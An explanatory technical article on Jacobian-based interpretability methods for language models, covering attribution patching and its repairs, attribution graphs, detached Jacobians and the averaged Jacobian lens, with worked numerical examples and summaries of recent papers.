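# Jacobian methods for separating the concepts that drive a language model's outputs from the rest of its activity

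## What a model's internal activity contains, and what a Jacobian measures

Jacobian methods identify which parts of a language model's internal activity affect its output, and how. They belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks produce their answers. A language model processes text by transforming long lists of unlabeled numbers. These numbers encode the topic of a conversation, the grammar of a sentence and the choice of the next word, mixed with much that nobody has identified. A Jacobian method estimates how the output would change if some part of this internal state changed slightly. The best-known example is the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It uses these estimates to list the words that the internal state makes the model more likely to produce. Other methods trace a single answer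 back to the components that contributed to it.

### From tokens to the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. A language model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The number of entries in each vector, called the model's width, is the same at every layer. The width is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Within each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately.

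Each block computes an update, and the network adds it to the vector the block received, so every token position has one running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, a late layer can use information from an early one. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information in two language models, found that the models wrote certain features into a few dimensions of the stream and that later layers read them from those same dimensions.

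After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the paper behind the Jacobian lens, describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token, and the stream at the last layer as encoding a prediction. The layers in between are harder to interpret because an activation, the vector at one position and one intermediate layer, has no ready-made translation into words.

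### Concepts as directions

A concept usually spreads over many of the 768 or 2,304 entries, and a single entry takes part in many unrelated computations. A better approximation than one concept per entry is to treat a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries, and its strength as how far the activation extends along that direction. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives the practical reason for this approximation, which is that in many experiments adding or removing the right vector strengthens, suppresses or replaces a concept in the model's behaviour.

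A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably represents far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed, in small networks trained on synthetic data, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that this is possible because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, so an activation that points strongly along one also registers faintly along others. This interference stays manageable when only a few features are active at a time, and nonlinear steps in the network can filter it out. In full-sized models, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests superposition but doesn't prove it.

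If superposition holds, there is no unique way to break an activation down into concepts. The model has more concept directions than dimensions, so many different combinations of directions can add up to the same vector. Any method that claims to list "the concepts present" therefore needs a rule for choosing among these combinations, and Jacobian methods base that rule on the model's output.

### The Jacobian and the first-order approximation

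Everything above a chosen layer is, mathematically, a function: an activation goes in and token scores come out. The Jacobian of that function is the table of its partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each entry of the activation. Each cell contains the rate at which one output changes as one input entry changes, with the others held still. If h is the activation, v a direction, α the size of a step along it and J the Jacobian at h, then

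output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + α · Jv

This first-order approximation treats the rest of the network as linear near h. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this formula to describe the effect of pushing an activation along a chosen direction. They note that for smooth networks the error grows with the square of the step size.

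Suppose the state is two numbers, (x, y), currently (2, 1), and the remaining layers compute two scores, A = x² + y and B = xy. At this point, A rises at a rate of 4 per unit of x and 1 per unit of y, while B rises at a rate of 1 per unit of x and 2 per unit of y. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 2). The table compares the changes in A predicted from the Jacobian with the true changes.

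| Step | Forecast change in A | True change in A |
|---|---|---|
| x up by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| x up by 3 | 12 | 21 |
| x up by 0.1, y down by 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| x up by 3, y down by 12 | 0 | 9 |

A step thirty times as large produces an error nine hundred times as large. In the two lower rows, the step is along the direction (1, −4), where the Jacobian predicts no change in A. For a small step, that is nearly right. Such directions make up the null space, and moving along them has no first-order effect on A. But the large step still moves A by 9, and even the small one lowers B from 2 to 1.26. Whether a direction can be treated as having no effect therefore depends on the size of the step and on which output is measured.

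For the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian has about 50,000 rows and 768 columns. It also differs for every activation, because the slope of a curved function varies from point to point. Researchers therefore seldom write it out in full. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes the two usual shortcuts, which both rely on automatic differentiation. A Jacobian–vector product takes one direction and returns the first-order change in all the scores. A vector–Jacobian product, which is ordinary backpropagation, works in reverse and carries a change in the scores back to the activation. An activation can also influence tokens several positions later, and for those the calculation holds the intervening text fixed as it appeared in the model's input.

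### Reading an activation and intervening on it

The simplest way to read an intermediate activation is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly. The result is what the model would predict if those layers contributed nothing further. *J-Space* applies the logit lens to layers 15 to 30 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers of that range, the top tokens are tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The tokens "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

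The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is a fair assumption for layers near the end of the model, because each layer adds to a shared running total. It is less accurate for earlier layers, because the layers also change how they encode information, and the readout can become unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the logit lens in effect replaces the Jacobian between the two layers with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

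Another common reading tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the two apart, but not that the model uses it. Likewise, "spider" in the Gemma readout could be a step on the way to "eight" or a by-product that no later layer uses, and the list of top tokens would look the same either way.

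To tell these apart, one has to change the activation and observe the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding value from a run on a different prompt. If the model stops predicting "eight" when the spider direction is ablated, but still predicts it when components of similar size along other directions are removed, then the computation depended on the spider direction.

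A Jacobian estimates what an intervention would do without carrying it out. This takes so little computation that researchers can apply it to thousands of components at once. However, as the table above shows, the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Removing a concept entirely is rarely a small change, so a researcher who finds a direction with a Jacobian still needs to test it with a real intervention on the prompt in question.

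Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about which direction caused the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that if v steers a model, then so does v plus any vector from the null space, and the two can't be told apart from behaviour alone. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The average difference in measured behaviour was small, with a Cohen's d (a standardized effect size) of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. The algebra is sound wherever a null space exists, but the experiment supports the argument less than it appears to, because a random perpendicular vector need not lie in the null space. The experiment mostly shows that adding an arbitrary vector of that size has little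 effect on these traits.

### Two kinds of background activity

When researchers talk about separating a model's concepts from its "background", the background can be either inert variation or automatic processing. Inert variation means that the activation differs from token to token along some direction without affecting the output. Automatic processing affects the output but never passes through a concept that the model could put into words.

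Some of the variation in a model's activations has little effect on its output. In the single-author preprint *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final activations of the smallest GPT-2. Removing the variation along both directions, while keeping the average value, did not reduce prediction quality on a test passage. Quemy also pushed the activation along various directions by 5% of its typical length and measured how far the predicted distribution moved. The average shift was 6.0 nats (a unit of divergence between probability distributions) for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the highest variance.

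A model still needs most of its residual stream. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, Quemy found that staying within 5% of the intact model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, takes 70–90% of the stream's width. The inert part of GPT-2's activity has a large share of the variance but spans very few directions. This varies by architecture, with a similar concentration in the middle layers of Qwen models and none in any layer of the one Pythia model tested. Because a few inert directions can hold so much variance, variance is a poor guide to the null space. This is a problem for Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space's size, which they based on the covariance of activations rather than on the Jacobian.

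A Jacobian offers a more direct way to look for inert directions. Its singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly the rest of the network amplifies them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) had already used this idea to rank directions by their importance to the next layer. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) applied the decomposition to a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, kept the 1,536 most amplified directions as "live" and dropped the other 768 as "quiet". They describe this step as denoising, and the trimmed activations did better than the originals on one benchmark of how easily concepts can be recovered. But a direction with little effect on average can have a large effect in a particular context, and they warn that quiet directions are not an exact null space and may carry meaning.

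Automatic processing shapes a model's output, so "noise" is the wrong word for it. The Jacobian lens looks for verbalizable information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as what a model does not output but could if asked. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. In a Spanish passage, they swapped the model's "Spanish" direction for its "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the answers to direct questions followed the swap almost every time, while the continuations hardly changed. The model used the swapped direction to talk about Spanish, but something else in its activity kept the text in Spanish.

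When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and altering the lens directions for numbers did not move the breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same alteration changed its answer from 46 to 65. The division therefore depends on the form in which information is available to the model, not on whether the model has it, and that form can change with the task.

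In these experiments, the part of an activation that the lens could express as a short list of words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Quemy cites this result as a larger-scale instance of the mismatch between variance and function in GPT-2. The comparison holds in that a small share of the variance has outsized effects in both cases. But the remaining 90% in Claude includes whatever keeps a Spanish text in Spanish and ends a line at the right point, unlike GPT-2's two idle directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. Scrambling the orientation of the part of the stream outside the interface for next-token prediction immediately redirected the model's behaviour, and did far more damage than shrinking that part.

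Most of the methods that follow separate nameable concepts from automatic processing, rather than signal from noise. The boundary depends partly on the method used. The standard Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can class a concept without a single-token name as automatic processing, even if the model could describe that concept in a sentence.

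## Attributing one output to internal components on a single prompt

Attribution methods use the Jacobian to estimate how much each attention head, neuron or other component contributed to a single answer on a single prompt. The basic method, attribution patching, is a first-order approximation to activation patching, which measures the contribution directly and is the usual reference point.

### From many patching runs to one backward pass

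Suppose a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and a researcher wants to know which components supplied the answer. Activation patching needs a second prompt that differs in the relevant fact, such as "City: Beijing, Country:". The researcher records all the activations on the Beijing prompt, then reruns the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by its Beijing value. The change in the log probability of "Spain" is that component's effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this pair of prompts in *AtP* (2024). Each component needs its own run, and they count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test when Chinchilla 70B processes a 1,024-token prompt.

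Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with a calculation:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt, store the activations and reduce the output to a single number L, here the log probability of "Spain".
2. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store the activations.
3. Backpropagate from L through the Barcelona run to obtain the gradient of L with respect to each stored activation.
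4. For each component, subtract the Barcelona activation from the Beijing one and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient.

For a component n, this gives

estimated effect = (n_Beijing − n_Barcelona) · ∂L/∂n

If a component's activation is (2, 0) on the Barcelona prompt and (1, 3) on the Beijing prompt, the difference is (−1, 3). The dot product of this difference with a gradient of (0.5, −0.1) is −0.8, so patching the component should lower the log probability of "Spain" by about 0.8.

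One backward pass is enough because L is a single number. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the layer above, so one pass gives every component's gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore yield estimates for all the components.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. The researcher ranks components by the size of their estimates and then runs real patches on those at the top. These patches correct any estimates that were too high, but a component whose estimate was too low may never be patched. The most serious errors are therefore those that push an important component's estimate towards zero.

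### How the gradient misses important components

If y = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, the sum is well above the cap of 1, so small changes to a or b don't affect y and both gradients are zero. Removing either one also leaves y at 1, because the other reaches the cap alone, but removing both lowers y to 0. Two components that can each produce an answer on their own would behave like this. Activation patching also misses such a pair if it tests one component at a time, so agreement between gradients and patching doesn't rule out the error.

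If a = 2 and b = 0 instead, the gradients are still zero, but removing a lowers y by 1. Attribution patching therefore misses an effect that a real patch would show.

Attention heads often saturate in this way. A head scores each available token position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises. At a relative score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching ranked far too low in Pythia-12B, an open model, were keys and queries whose patches changed attention substantially.

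Cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects is a separate problem. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, the total is 0.2. If the linear approximation then overstates the size of the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, 25 times too small, and the component nearly drops out of the ranking.

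Normalisation distorts the estimates for large components, such as the whole residual stream at one position. Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. A simplified version of this step divides the vector by its length. If a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), both vectors have length 1, so the output changes by (−1, +1). The gradient at (1, 0) predicts a change of (0, +1), missing the loss of the first entry, because stretching or shrinking a vector along its own direction doesn't alter the normalised result. Treating the divisor as a constant, as Nanda recommended, makes this prediction exact.

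### Repairs and their agreement with real patches

AtP*, a modified method from Kramár and colleagues, addresses attention saturation and cancellation. For keys and queries, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient at those weights, so the linear approximation starts after the softmax instead of before it. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

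To reduce cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer's response was cancelling a component's direct effect, the effect reappears in the pass that omits that layer. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose estimates this step improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if other paths were cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

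The tests measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching components in blocks or random subsets, and AtP* improved on it further. AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. They compared rankings and present no evidence on whether the estimated effects are the right size.

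*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates themselves with real patching effects. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the two forward passes and the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique distributes an output score backwards through a network while trying to preserve its total. The backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, including the normalisation divisor. It also holds constant the factor by which an activation function such as GELU multiplies its input, even though that factor depends on the input. Where a network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, the method halves the result to avoid counting it twice.

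For the capped sum, holding a factor constant gives the correct effect of removing both inputs but the wrong effect of removing only one. At a = b = 1, the cap reduces a sum of 2 to an output of 1, so it acts as multiplication by one half. With that factor fixed, each input has a coefficient of 0.5. The predicted change from removing both is therefore −1, which is correct, but the predicted change from removing only one is −0.5, when the true change is zero.

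Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching (RelP) on 100 pairs of sentences of the form "When B and A went to the bar, B gave a drink to", which the model should complete with A. The table shows how well attribution patching (AtP) and RelP each correlate with activation patching for four of the eight models. In each pair of values, AtP is on the left and RelP is on the right.

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP / RelP | Attention outputs, AtP / RelP | Residual stream, AtP / RelP |
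|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The improvement for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956, is the most striking result but also the least typical. Attribution patching was already accurate for MLP outputs in Gemma2-2B, and it was slightly more accurate than relevance patching for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, the correlations for relevance patching are only 0.55 to 0.62, so the estimates account for roughly 30 to 39% of the variation in the true effects. The architecture alone can't explain this, because the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Size may be the reason, but one 7-billion-parameter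 model on one grammatical task is weak evidence. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all half the true effect would still score 1.

Integrated gradients, another fix that takes more computation, averages the gradient along a path from a reference value to the actual one. On the capped sum, with a path starting at zero, it also gives each input a share of 0.5. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both methods to find the internal features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, while using a fraction of the computation.

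### Attribution graphs

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together, and single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses both problems by graphing the steps between the prompt and one output token. Most of the graph's nodes are sparse features, which are learned directions, only a few of them active at a time.

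The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder on prompts for which an 18-layer model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of these prompts.

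For any one prompt, they remove the remaining discrepancy by construction. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values from the original run, and they add error nodes, which contain whatever part of each MLP output the features fail to reproduce. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With those quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so each edge of the graph has a simple value:

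edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (change in t's input per unit of s)

The second factor comes from a Jacobian that treats attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs as constants. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold is applied. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one ends there. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes.

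Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model wrote "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and end at a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

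Interventions can test the edges of an attribution graph. On the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The graph separated the two paths correctly but did not predict the exact answer. The interventions kept attention patterns at their original values, so they could not reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

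Ameisen and colleagues also measured how faithful the graphs are in general. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the error was already substantial. It grew with each further layer, moderately in direction and severely in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size arises because the local replacement model holds the normalisation divisors constant. This makes the effect of a single patch easier to estimate, but over many layers it removes the rescaling that would limit the growth of a disturbance.

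These are the developers' own figures. Anthropic released the code in May 2025, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked together on replications and extensions. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a classifier trained on the structure of such graphs can predict which steps of a model's written reasoning contain errors. This result does not establish that the graphs' edges are faithful, because a classifier can use any regular difference between the graphs of correct and incorrect steps.

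### Exact reconstruction and random weights

The local replacement model matches the original output because its error nodes add back the difference between the two. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* obtains an exact match without error nodes or additional training. In many open models, each operation can be written as multiplying the input x by a matrix A(x) that depends on x. Golden computes each A(x) on the prompt, holds it constant and takes the Jacobian of the resulting linear function, which he calls the detached Jacobian. This produces one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's input embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output embedding, the final vector from which it predicts the next token. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error is below 10⁻¹³ for models as large as Qwen 3 14B.

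An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error is smaller at higher precision, as expected if the match is an algebraic identity and rounding is the only source of error.

The Swish activation function shows why this identity doesn't predict the effects of interventions. Swish multiplies x by a factor, sigmoid(x). At x = 1, the factor is 0.731 and so is the output. Holding the factor constant turns the function into 0.731x, which reproduces this output exactly. If x rises to 1.1, the true output rises by 0.094, but the constant factor predicts a rise of only 0.073 because it ignores the growth in sigmoid(x). The ordinary derivative, 0.928, predicts a rise of 0.093, but multiplying it by x = 1 gives 0.928 instead of the correct output. Neither map both reproduces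 the output and accurately predicts the change. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input, not at nearby ones.

Reconstruction at a single input is also a weak constraint. For any input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns x into y exactly but contains no information about the network that connects them. Golden's matrices contain much more, since he derives them from the model's weights, but the tiny reconstruction error doesn't show this. His other results are more informative. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the dominant output directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to plausible continuations such as "most" and "first", and the dominant input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also intervened on the model, using matrices from individual layers to steer it towards a concept in unrelated text. Relevance patching holds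 many of the same factors constant, so its correlations with activation patching, from 0.55 in Qwen2-7B to 0.99 in the smaller GPT-2 models, are a better guide than reconstruction error to what such linear maps can predict.

The identity would also hold in a network with random weights, because it depends on the form of the operations and not on anything the model learned. This kind of problem prompted one of the first systematic validity checks for attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. The test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Maps from plain gradients did, but guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to suppress negative signals,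 produced nearly the same maps even after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the image.

Researchers now also use randomised networks as a baseline for interpreting language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that sparse features extracted from transformers with random weights received automated interpretability ratings similar to those for trained models. Coherent-looking features are therefore poor evidence of learned computation unless a random baseline scores lower. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, and comparison with real patches is a more demanding check, because an attribution can depend on the trained weights and still misjudge what a component does.

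### Attributing a feature's indirect effects

Attribution can also start from a sparse feature and identify which words it promotes. The usual method applies the logit lens to the feature's direction, but this captures only the feature's direct effect on the output. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also includes the effects that pass through later layers.

Each block adds an update to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is I + J, where the identity matrix I stands for the part that passes through unchanged and J for the block's response. For two blocks in sequence, the product expands to

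(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The four terms are the direct path, the path through the first block, the path through the second and the path through both. The logit lens keeps only the direct path, I. Query Lens computes the whole product for the blocks above the feature, applies it to the feature's direction and then applies the unembedding. The Jacobian lens also uses a Jacobian to carry activations to the final layer, but averages it over many prompts. A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the feature to the input embeddings and lists the tokens that would activate the feature most strongly.

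Lee and colleagues tested both versions on features from four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For the output side, they artificially activated each feature in 100 neutral sentence openings, recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking, and counted how many of them were among the 25 tokens each method had listed. For the input side, they compared the listed tokens with those that activated the feature most strongly in ordinary text. The table gives the average overlap in percent. The last column gives the best result from setting the feature directly to one of three fixed values.

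| Model and side | Logit lens | Query Lens | Direct setting of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, output | 12.6 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-3-270M, output | 6.1 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, output | 7.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, output | 8.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, input | 7.8 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, input | 1.9 | 21.7 | 14.5 |

The gains on the input side are large. On the output side, Query Lens identifies about four of the 25 promoted tokens in GPT-2 Small, compared with about three for the logit lens, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap for Qwen-3-1.7B. Query Lens's advantage grows with the number of layers between the feature and the output, which supports the claim that indirect effects account for the difference. But both methods also become less accurate as the number of layers grows, possibly because the Jacobian describes small changes around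 one reference input, whereas the test activates a feature strongly in many different sentences.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. They fitted low-rank maps from features to the responses of later layers in GPT-2 Small, and maps ending at the same layer overlapped much more than maps ending at different layers. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the overlap measure compares the directions in which a layer writes its response, not the directions from which it reads. Two maps ending at the same layer could share write directions simply because the same layer produces both responses.

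## The averaged Jacobian lens and how it divides an activation

A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when a direction is active and how the model uses that direction on this particular prompt. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over many prompts to isolate the general tendency.

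### The lens matrix and the readout

Let h_l,t be the residual stream at layer l and token position t, and h_final,t′ the stream at the final layer and position t′. The lens matrix for layer l is

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Gurnee and colleagues average over all source positions t, all target positions t′ at or after t, and about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text resembling a model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, as wide as the residual stream. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they leave the final block out of the derivative because including it sometimes added noise to the readouts.

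To read an activation h at layer l, the lens skips the remaining layers and computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

Here J_l converts the activation to the coordinates of the final layer, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Each row of W_U J_l is one token's J-lens vector at layer l. Apart from the normalisation, the token's lens score is the dot product of this vector with an activation. The vector points in the direction in which a small push raises the token's output score fastest, averaged over contexts and over the current and later positions. A high lens score for "spider" therefore means that the activation has a large component in a direction that tends to lead to the word "spider", possibly many tokens later.

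The first-order formula for steering adds a predicted change to a starting output. The lens has no starting output and treats the entire activation as the change. Its scores therefore describe the activation in the model's vocabulary rather than predict the next token.

### What the average keeps

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Normalisation is left out. In two contexts, the Jacobians from some layer to the output are

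context 1: [[1, 0.8], [0, 0.5]]

context 2: [[1, −0.8], [0, 0.5]]

The average of the two is [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]. For the activation h = (0.4, 2), the three matrices give these scores:

| Matrix | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Context 2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In context 1, each unit of the activation's second entry raises A's score by 0.8, and in context 2 it lowers A's score by the same amount. These effects cancel in the average, so the lens ranks B above A in both contexts. That ranking is wrong in context 1, where the activation favours A. The lens misses the effect on A because averaging keeps only what the contexts have in common.

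Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turned this into a general rule. For any direction v of length 1, the length of J_l v is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the response to v, taken case by case
- the consistency of that response across later token positions, from 0 to 1
- its consistency across contexts, from 0 to 1

The example has only one position, so the middle factor is 1. The second entry of the activation produces the responses (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, 0.5), each of length 0.94. Their average is (0, 0.5), which has length 0.5, so the entry's consistency across contexts is 0.5/0.94, or 0.53. The first entry produces (1, 0) in both contexts, so its consistency is 1. The two entries have almost equally strong effects in each context, but the lens gives the first twice the weight of the second.

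Ostrow and colleagues give the topic of a document as an example of something consistent across positions, since it stays the same from word to word while the type of word keeps changing. A prompt that begins by declaring today "opposite day" would lower the consistency across contexts, because the model has to process familiar concepts differently. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, they found that its largest singular values differed visibly from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts. A lens readout therefore describes what an activation usually does, which may differ from what it does on a particular prompt.

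### What it costs to fit a lens

Each prompt takes one backward pass per entry of the residual stream because the output is a vector, whereas attribution patching needs only one pass because its output is a single number. The pass for entry i sums that entry over all positions in the final layer and computes the derivative of the sum with respect to every activation in earlier layers. A token can't influence the positions before it, so only the same and later positions contribute to each derivative. Averaging the derivatives over source positions and prompts gives row i of each layer's matrix.

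Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, follows this recipe. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) defines the lens with a sum over target positions instead of an average. For prompts of equal length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes from the readout.

For a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, fitting a lens on 1,000 prompts takes about 2.3 million backward passes. Far fewer prompts seem to be enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten prompts recovered hidden concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that additional prompts brought modest gains. A 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so a lens fitted on ten such prompts averages over more than 80,000 pairs, although pairs from one text are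 far from independent. According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens.

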